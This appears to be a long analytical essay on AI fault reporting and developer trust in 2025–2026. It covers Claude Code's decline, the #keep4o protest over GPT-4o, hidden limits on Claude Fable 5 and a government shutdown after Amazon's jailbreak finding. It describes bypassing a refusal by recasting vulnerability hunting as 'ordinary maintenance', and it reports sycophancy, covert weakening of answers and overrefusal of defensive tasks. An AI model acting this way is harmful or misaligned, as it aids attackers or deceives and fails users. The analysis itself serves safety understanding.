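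Several people in the discussion had noticed no decline, and some said they split their work into small steps and checked each one closely. Long sessions in which Claude works alone depend more on its reasoning and give a fault more time to do damage. This difference supports the argument that power users notice faults that others miss, but a developer that heard only from them would overestimate how many people were affected.

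### More detailed reports from less trusting users

Anthropic's explanations lagged behind its fixes. On 6 April Cherny defended the medium setting as a "sweet spot" for most users and pointed out that a message in the program had announced it. Anthropic reversed the setting the next day and fixed the idle-session bug on 10 April. Yet when Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company pointed to a post by Cherny from 6 March. The article appeared on 16 April, the day Anthropic introduced the word limit.

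Claude Code users described feeling "gaslit", meaning that Anthropic had made them doubt what they could see for themselves. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and one who appreciated Anthropic's postmortem still did not trust that every problem was fixed. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief at a software consultancy, says that during an incident developers most want the company to acknowledge that it is investigating, even before it knows the cause.

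Anthropic received some unusually detailed reports during these weeks, contrary to the simple claim that users who lose trust stop sending good ones. Laurenzo's was one of them. Another user publicly posted the reference numbers of five sessions sent as feedback, which let Anthropic's staff find the transcripts without exposing them to everyone else. Cherny, commenting as bcherny, wrote that he had read all five. In the turns where he identified that Claude had invented facts, it had done no reasoning, although the user had chosen the high setting. He said that Anthropic was investigating, but the postmortem does not mention this problem.

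Cherny also suggested a workaround. Another commenter complained that Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's issue while its staff were still looking into a possible fault. Even so, a user tried the workaround and posted the numbers of three more sessions in which Claude still performed badly. Cherny's prompt, specific reply seems to have kept evidence coming during the dispute.

One explanation is that these users had lost confidence in the product but still thought reporting was worthwhile. Laurenzo wrote that "Claude has been good to us" and that she was posting because she hoped Anthropic could fix the problems (PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). She apparently still trusted Anthropic to read the report and act on it. People who depend on a tool for their work also gain a lot from a fix, so even a modest chance of getting one may justify hours of analysis.

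Yet Laurenzo's team had already switched to another provider, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026). This fits Brian Barry's argument that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to complain. But in July, AMD announced that it would use Claude across its engineering teams (Fortune, 2026). The same partnership committed Anthropic to using AMD's chips, so the announcement is weak evidence of what the engineers thought.

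These reports were also made in public, as the earlier model predicts for people who expect less from a private channel. But Claude Code has a public issue tracker, and its users may have just reported problems in the usual place. Nobody outside the company would know if private reports had fallen by half while the public ones became longer and angrier.

Public reporting did little harm in this case, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a coding tool has become forgetful. Anthropic promised to explain product changes more fully on a new account for developers, but less than two months later it was in another dispute, over hidden limits in Claude Fable 5.

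### How much the internal checks missed

Developers had internal warnings about two of the seven faults. OpenAI's testers had sensed the problem with GPT-4o, and Anthropic's tests had measured a small loss from reducing Claude's default reasoning. The other five changes passed internal checks without a recorded warning. Even in those cases, users mostly supplied the symptoms, and engineers had to find the causes.

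Users can also be wrong about a decline. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding tool Codex was getting steadily worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found smaller faults and changes in behaviour over time, but no single large fault. Axios mentions that such complaints may arise because people get used to a tool that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws. A company that received only angry complaints, without logs or examples, would struggle to tell a real decline from a change in users' perceptions.

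Companies choose which causes to list in their own postmortems, and they have a commercial reason to thank their customers. A company's admission that its tests failed is more believable because it is embarrassing. But reporters checked only one of these postmortems against many employees' accounts, and it turned out to understate an internal warning. Nobody has examined Anthropic's two in the same way.

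Only the GPT-4o case was mainly about safety. Worse code can be a safety problem too, and Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, using a measure that included security problems. But a programmer usually notices when code fails and has good reason to complain, whereas someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages may be grateful for the encouragement. Users are therefore probably less likely to report a fault that endangers them than the faults in Anthropic's two cases.

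## Content analyses of the Keep4o movement

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users who were grateful to it campaigned on social media for its return under the hashtag #keep4o. Researchers have since analysed thousands of their posts and tested whether newer models had changed in the way the protesters described.

### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. It gave no advance notice, as the programmer Willison (2025) pointed out. Users protested, and the next day Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. On 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

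In September OpenAI began switching some messages to other models. OpenAI had announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that reasoning models would handle sensitive conversations. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing this on "sensitive and emotional topics". According to The Decoder, each switch lasted for one message, and ChatGPT disclosed it only if the user asked which model was answering.

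On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

### What the posts were about

Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X that contained the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them by written definitions. About 7% were too fragmentary to interpret. The table shows the main theme of each of the other 57,419.

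| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and users' trust in the company | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Campaigning | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o's distinctive value | 9.5% |
| Changes to the model's behaviour, including switching | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI managed the replacement | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

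The largest theme, with 8,787 posts, covers complaints that OpenAI had ignored, misled or provoked its users. The true number of posts about distrust could be higher, because each post could have only one main theme, or lower, because Wu has not yet compared the themes assigned by the model with human judgement. Wu has compared only the model's labels for why people wanted to keep GPT-4o, using 200 posts, and found reasonable agreement.

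Users made demands in nearly half the posts. In 46% of these posts, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or accept some other responsibility. In 42%, they wanted it to restore or keep GPT-4o, and in 21%, they objected to changes in how the model behaved. Only 1% included requests for refunds or other compensation. The demands for explanations suggest that many of these users had not given up on getting an answer.

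### Attachment and loss of choice

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first nine days of the protest. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts, including replies, from 381 accounts. They found emotional attachment to GPT-4o in 27% of posts and practical dependence on it in 13%. The 13% figure probably overstates how many people relied on the model for work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) mentioned productivity, and most of the others were counted as practical dependence because the writer felt understood by the model or bonded with it.

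Lai also used word lists to test whether losing a choice made people more likely to protest about their rights. Of the posts that described the change in coercive terms such as "forced", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. But only 31 posts used such terms, and ten accounts wrote 28% of the whole sample, so a few people could account for much of the difference. Another 41 posts that mentioned losing a choice without using coercive words were no more likely than the rest to discuss rights.

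Few people in either study talked about moving to another service. Lai suggests users saw GPT-4o's personality as tied to OpenAI, so leaving would not have brought it back. This fits Hirschman's idea that people complain when they cannot easily leave. However, anyone who had happily switched to a rival had little reason to use the hashtag.

The protesters often addressed the company directly. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 291 went to Altman or to OpenAI's own account.

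### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said the newer models were cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship. They ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 replies.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
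|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in recognising crises and avoiding unsafe advice were not. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher for avoiding unsafe advice, by 9.68 to 7.64.

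Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. Their study cannot establish this, because they did not test the product the protesters used. They tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the main GPT-5 model, and accessed all three models through OpenAI's API, without ChatGPT's memory or its switching between models. The first author's company owns the scoring system, and no human experts checked its scores. Every model averaged almost 9 for empathy, so the scale also left little room to detect a difference in warmth.

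The researchers suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users showed no similar devotion to it. The researchers attribute this to o4-mini being mainly a model for developers, although ChatGPT also offered it until February 2026.

OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints that it was cold. The study is therefore weak evidence against what users said about tone, but it gives a reason to doubt that the model they preferred was safer in a crisis.

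### What a developer could learn from the protest

OpenAI learned something from the protest about how attached people were to GPT-4o. In a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025), an OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that there were "strange things going on on a scale I didn't appreciate" before the company tried to remove the model. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April, when it withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, compared with 6,270 accounts in Wu's study.

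The protest was probably not the only reason for the new tests. Shortly before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI had already admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency.

Users also supplied technical information about the switching. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex examined which messages triggered it and found that harmless personal messages often did. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI took questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, users complained that OpenAI had switched models when they grumbled about work or described fictional violence in a Dungeons & Dragons game.

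Complaints like these can help a developer correct a safety measure, but they reveal only its false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Suppose a system that looks only for these signs catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would correctly switch 450 and wrongly switch 9,995, so about 96% of switches would be mistakes. Many users would have good reason to complain, but the people who sent the 50 missed messages would probably say nothing. A developer that relaxed the system until the complaints stopped could remove most of the protection without noticing.

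To use the complaints safely, a developer could start with the 4,540 posts in Wu's data about changes to the model's behaviour. It could ask some of the writers to share the conversations they had complained about, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Code sessions, and have clinicians judge whether each switch was necessary. The clinicians would also need to review a random sample of emotional conversations in which no switch occurred.

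Posts about attachment need a different analysis, because Wu's categories do not separate people GPT-4o helped from people it may have harmed. One user in Lai's sample wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression and was "my everything". The post could describe a real benefit, a dangerous dependence or both. A developer would have to ask the user more about their life to find out.

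### When users want a risky behaviour back

OpenAI treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a risk when it displaces people's relationships, obligations or well-being. According to Fast Company, Altman wrote in August 2025 that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being". Fortune (2025) reported in November on seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions and that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings.

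For its October update, OpenAI asked clinicians to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o in difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers to people who showed signs of emotional reliance, and 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI set the standard for a desirable answer, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Many protesters wanted the older behaviour back. Posts objecting to changes in the model's behaviour included complaints about unnecessary warnings, crisis-style replies and measures to discourage attachment. A model that discourages attachment will seem cold to someone already attached to it, so some of these complaints may mean the measures are working as OpenAI intended.

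OpenAI met several of the protesters' demands. According to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, it kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for another six months and made GPT-5 warmer, saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In December, Storyboard18 reported that OpenAI had stopped switching models automatically, including moving sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, because it considered GPT-5.2 Instant good enough to handle them. In January, OpenAI also promised to address "overly cautious or preachy responses".

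If the clinicians' ratings are right, bringing GPT-4o back exposed some subscribers to worse answers when they were most vulnerable. Switching their sensitive messages to another model reduced this risk without removing GPT-4o, but it was the main complaint in the Reddit session.

Refusing users' demands can also create safety risks. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model for themselves. These versions may lack ChatGPT's safeguards, and their users have less reason to tell OpenAI when something goes wrong. The scores for unsafe advice suggest that a newer model may also be worse in some respects. Before dismissing a complaint as attachment to an old model, a developer should check whether that model handled some situations better.

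### How OpenAI treated the protesters

Someone can accept that OpenAI had good reasons to change GPT-4o and still object to how it did so. Subscribers who had selected GPT-4o received some answers from another model without notice in the conversation. OpenAI had presented the switching as a safeguard for "acute distress" and did not confirm that it also covered other emotional topics until users had noticed. The secrecy also made fault reports less useful, since users who do not know which model answered cannot accurately report its faults.

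Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should offer transparency when they cannot offer control. OpenAI could have kept the safeguard and labelled each switched message, though the labels would also help people learn to avoid triggering the safeguard.

Campaigners also accused OpenAI of breaking its promises. Altman had promised plenty of notice, but the company announced GPT-4o's final removal only about two weeks in advance. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust". The petition *Save GPT-4o* disputes OpenAI's usage figure of 0.1% because automatic switching had moved people to other models and free users could not choose GPT-4o. If the figure includes free users, it understates how popular the model was among people who could select it.

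Some OpenAI staff made matters worse by mocking GPT-4o. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November Roon, an OpenAI employee, called the model "insufficiently aligned" and wrote "I hope it dies soon", then deleted the post. *Why Keep4o / Timeline*, a record nonoxvs wrote from the users' side, states that another employee held a "4o funeral" the day after OpenAI announced the model's retirement. Roon's post expressed a serious view about safety, but people who see staff joke about a model's death may be less willing to tell the company how much they depend on it.

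Angry users also made it harder for OpenAI to answer them. The Reddit session drew more than 1,200 comments, and staff replied to only a small fraction. OpenAI said users had downvoted some of its replies so heavily that Reddit might have hidden them.

### Whether protesters stopped reporting

Wu and Lai both studied public posts under a single hashtag, written by people who chose to join a campaign, so their samples could not include users who preferred GPT-5, left without comment or complained privately. Neither measured whether protesters stopped using OpenAI's official feedback channels.

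The protesters kept complaining in public. Wu found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, six months after the first removal. Some campaigners also turned to government. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, a campaign site, cites Wu's 61,846 posts alongside a survey of 645 people prepared for state attorneys general. OpenAI may have encouraged public protest by restoring GPT-4o within a day or so, much faster than most private reports get a response.

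OpenAI could find out whether private reporting fell by comparing written feedback from subscribers who regularly chose GPT-4o with feedback from similar subscribers who did not, before and after users discovered the switching. The comparison should leave out complaints about the switching, because a surge in those could hide a fall in other reports.

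## The disputes over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Wednesday it apologised for weakening some of the model's answers without telling users, and on Friday night it took the model offline because of an order from the US government. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards.

Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic released to the general public. The company had previously limited these models to selected organisations because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It released Mythos 5 on the same day. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted partners.

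### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic published a 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, with Fable 5. Within hours, readers found a paragraph about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would use "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Fable's limits on cybersecurity and biology were visible to users, who saw a notice when their request was passed to a less powerful model.

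Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It defended them as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Such people can also learn from a visible block when to try different wording, which is probably the best argument for hiding it.

Three requests in 10,000 is a small share, but AI researchers would have sent nearly all of them. If people working on frontier AI sent 0.3% of all requests, for instance, the limits would have affected one in ten of theirs. Many outside safety testers do similar work.

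The critics included AI safety experts who typically side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI for research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

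On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the software that detects such requests.

### Why hidden limits spoil fault reports

Most critics were concerned about fairness and access to research. Hidden limits also affect safety reporting, because a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether a fault in the model or a policy caused it.

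Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 requests about training models. Ordinary faults spoil 20 of the answers, and hidden limits weaken another 100. If the researcher reports all 120, five out of six will describe something the company did on purpose, and its staff may start to discount the researcher's reports. If the researcher assumes that every poor answer is deliberate and reports none, the company never hears about the 20 real faults.

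People whose requests never trigger the limits cannot be sure of that, so they may become suspicious too. In the earlier model of a reporter's decision, a trusting user thought the developer had a 0.5 chance of acting on a report, and a private report was worth 10. If the user now thinks half of poor answers are deliberate, that chance falls to 0.25 and the report is worth 0.25 × 40 − 8 − 2 = 0. Posting publicly is still worth 4, so the user switches to a public complaint, even without being angry or expecting punishment.

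The company would also find it harder to correct its detection software, because users can object to a mistaken block only if they know about it. When a harmless request triggers a hidden block, the user sees only a mediocre answer. OpenAI's unannounced switching between models caused a similar problem.

Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, so people who had read it knew that such limits existed, but they could not tell which answers were affected. The disclosure may have spread this uncertainty to every user who heard about it, but keeping the policy secret would have done more damage if users had discovered it. After the complaints about Claude Code that spring, some users already suspected Anthropic of hiding changes.

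### Whether testers gave up

No tester appears to have announced giving up on Anthropic because of the hidden limits. The policy lasted about a day, and the government's order ended public access to the model two days later. Any drop in reports about Fable between 12 June and 1 July would not be evidence of lost trust, because the public could not use the model.

The closest evidence comes from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI flaws. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes how the company ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable on release day. Eleven worked, compared with 91 against Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. The shutdown interrupted the testing, so the true number for Fable was probably higher. On 16 June, a week after the hidden limits came to light, 0DIN said it would resume testing as soon as Fable returned.

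0DIN's business is finding jailbreaks, and Hall's post also advertises its scanning software, so the company had reasons to continue whatever it thought of Anthropic. An unpaid volunteer who felt deceived might have decided differently. Amazon's researchers were also testing Fable that week, but they were not ordinary volunteers either.

### What Amazon found and whom it told first

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and was among the first companies to receive a Mythos model for finding flaws in their own software.

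Researchers gave Fable code with security weaknesses. Fable refused to look for the weaknesses when asked directly, but helped when the researchers described the task as ordinary maintenance. In most cases it listed weaknesses. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a weakness, which Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon probably told Anthropic about the problem before it told the government, but nobody has published the date or time it contacted Anthropic. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was still unclear when that first contact took place. Three days later, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon had "promptly notified Anthropic" before Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June. They had spoken to more than half a dozen people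 on various sides, but some of these people were familiar with Amazon, which had an interest in appearing to have told Anthropic first, as is usual.

Anthropic's timeline omits when it received the report. The company had read it by Friday evening, when it published a response. Even if Amazon found the problem within hours of the release, Anthropic had no more than about two days to deal with it before Jassy's call. Under its promise to acknowledge reports within three business days, Anthropic would have had until Friday just to confirm receipt of one sent on release day. For an ordinary software flaw, CERT would have allowed 45 days before publication.

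Amazon's reason for telling the government is also disputed. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy brought up the finding on a call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private.

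### From Thursday's call to Friday's shutdown

Jassy spoke to Bessent that same Thursday. He described the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning. What they said is not public.

Accounts differ on how the events of Friday 12 June began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details.

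At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its foreign employees, access to either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and Fable stopped answering at 9:59 p.m.

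No US government had done this to a commercial AI model before. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

### Whether Anthropic dismissed the report

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access "rather than dismissing as isolated". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a similarly described source said Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

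David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, made the accusation under his own name. He wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's public statement that evening called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" and did not promise a fix. The statement makes it easy to believe that the company played down the report, whether or not it also refused to act.

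But these accounts mostly concern what Anthropic told the government on Friday, after Jassy's call. Neither company has published what Anthropic told Amazon's researchers before Thursday, so it is unclear whether a dismissive reply led Amazon to contact the government.

### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not released any ability unique to Mythos. The company stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it because the other models were publicly available.

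Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She explains in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used known weaknesses and others they had planted, and that turning the model's output into working tests took several manual steps. She does not consider this a bypass, because people who defend software need a model to find, fix and test weaknesses in this way. She told the Washington Examiner that the government's decision rested on "a misread of the research paper" (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

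Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, but it did choose her as a reviewer. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also commented on the report, telling the Wall Street Journal that Fable had found bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for the controls to end, though most of them had not seen the report. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* summarises their argument that other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same work.

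Officials disagreed, and the government ran its own tests but has not published them. One official told Axios that other models on the market were not a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. That is a reason to worry about what a better jailbreak of Fable might unlock, but it is not evidence against Anthropic's point that this one unlocked nothing new.

### How Anthropic got its models back

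Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, but on Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic then wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) both found its first changes inadequate.

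On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, almost three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That can be true even if CAISI had asked for more work on this technique.

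### The stricter classifier

Anthropic's main technical fix was a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and Fable had launched with a larger one than any earlier model. Security workers were already joking on launch day about the simple defensive tasks that Fable refused.

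Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying to would make the model worse for defenders. Her first prediction was wrong, at least for this technique, but the second was apparently right. On 2 July she published another post, "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

The false alarms matter for reporting because professional software testers are among the people most likely to encounter them. These testers may move their work to another company's model, where they will notice that model's faults instead of Fable's. The new blocks are visible, however, so users who stay can report the mistaken ones.

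### A scale for jailbreaks

Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

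| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

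The sum of the scores sets a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the result if they think the sum understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

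If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain. The jailbreak that led to the shutdown of a model used by hundreds of millions of people would then rank at the bottom of the scale. Officials might well have rejected that score in June, but the scale would have narrowed the dispute to whether weaker models could produce the same output, which CAISI could have tested in a few days.

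Under the discoverability criterion, a jailbreak that a trusted person reports privately gets the lowest score, and the same jailbreak gets the highest once it is public. This makes sense as a measure of danger, since more attackers can use a published technique. But it could also encourage someone whose private report has gone unanswered to post the jailbreak, because doing so could raise its priority.

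The scale partly meets the demands of Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who wanted developers to publish their grading criteria and allow an independent appeal. Reporters can now see the criteria in draft. Anthropic still does the grading, and the draft doesn't describe an appeal process.

### New channels, and what they have produced

When the model returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for people who find ways to get Fable to help with cyberattacks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to start putting temporary defences in place for the most severe cases as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

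Constant monitoring helps when a report arrives on a Friday night and would otherwise wait until Monday. It might not have helped in June, when Anthropic had the report but disagreed about its importance. The HackerOne programme does more for ordinary researchers, who previously had less obvious places to send this kind of jailbreak.

It is hard to tell whether any of this has worked. In late November, Anthropic's page on the severity scale still described it as an early draft and gave no results from the HackerOne programme. The company does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or confirmed through the programme, their levels on the scale, or how quickly the monitoring team responds. The classifier's 99% figure from June covers only one known technique, and there is no matching figure for false alarms. Anthropic could easily publish all of this without revealing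 any jailbreaks.

Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to give officials earlier access to its most capable models. Anyone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic can now expect that officials may hear about it too. This will reassure some people, because the company cannot quietly bury the finding. Others may remember that the last such finding led to everyone losing access to the model for almost three weeks. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues joked about their company having "snitched", and that some were sorry they never got to use Fable. People who rely on the model for work have a new reason not to report a minor jailbreak, though no one is known to have withheld one.

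### Whether this was a failure of trust

The sequence of events in the second dispute gives little support to the claim that testers who lose faith in a developer's private channel take their reports elsewhere. Amazon seems to have reported the flaw promptly, and through the private channel first. It then told the government within two days, perhaps by chance and perhaps because officials had asked. Anthropic did not learn of the flaw any later as a result.

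Amazon's position was also too unusual for its behaviour to show how other reporters would act. An independent researcher who feels ignored can post on social media but cannot raise the matter with the Treasury secretary, and does not have billions of dollars at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, so Jassy probably did not want the model shut down. Amazon kept working with Anthropic afterwards, first on reviewing the evidence and then on the severity scale.

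The claim would have more support if Amazon's researchers had received a dismissive reply before Thursday and Jassy had called because of it. The source who accused Anthropic of dismissing the report may have meant that this happened. Dated messages between the two companies could show whether it did.

Distrust between Anthropic and the government probably mattered more. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to prevent their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Relations improved in April, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about releasing Mythos, but soon worsened again. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave about 50 more organisations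 access to Mythos than the 111 the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

Officials denied that the Pentagon dispute influenced the decision. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, was not convinced and told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Officials who trusted the company might have accepted its explanation on Friday morning, or at least given it more than 90 minutes. A report's consequences can therefore depend on relations between its recipients, which the person who wrote it cannot control or easily predict.

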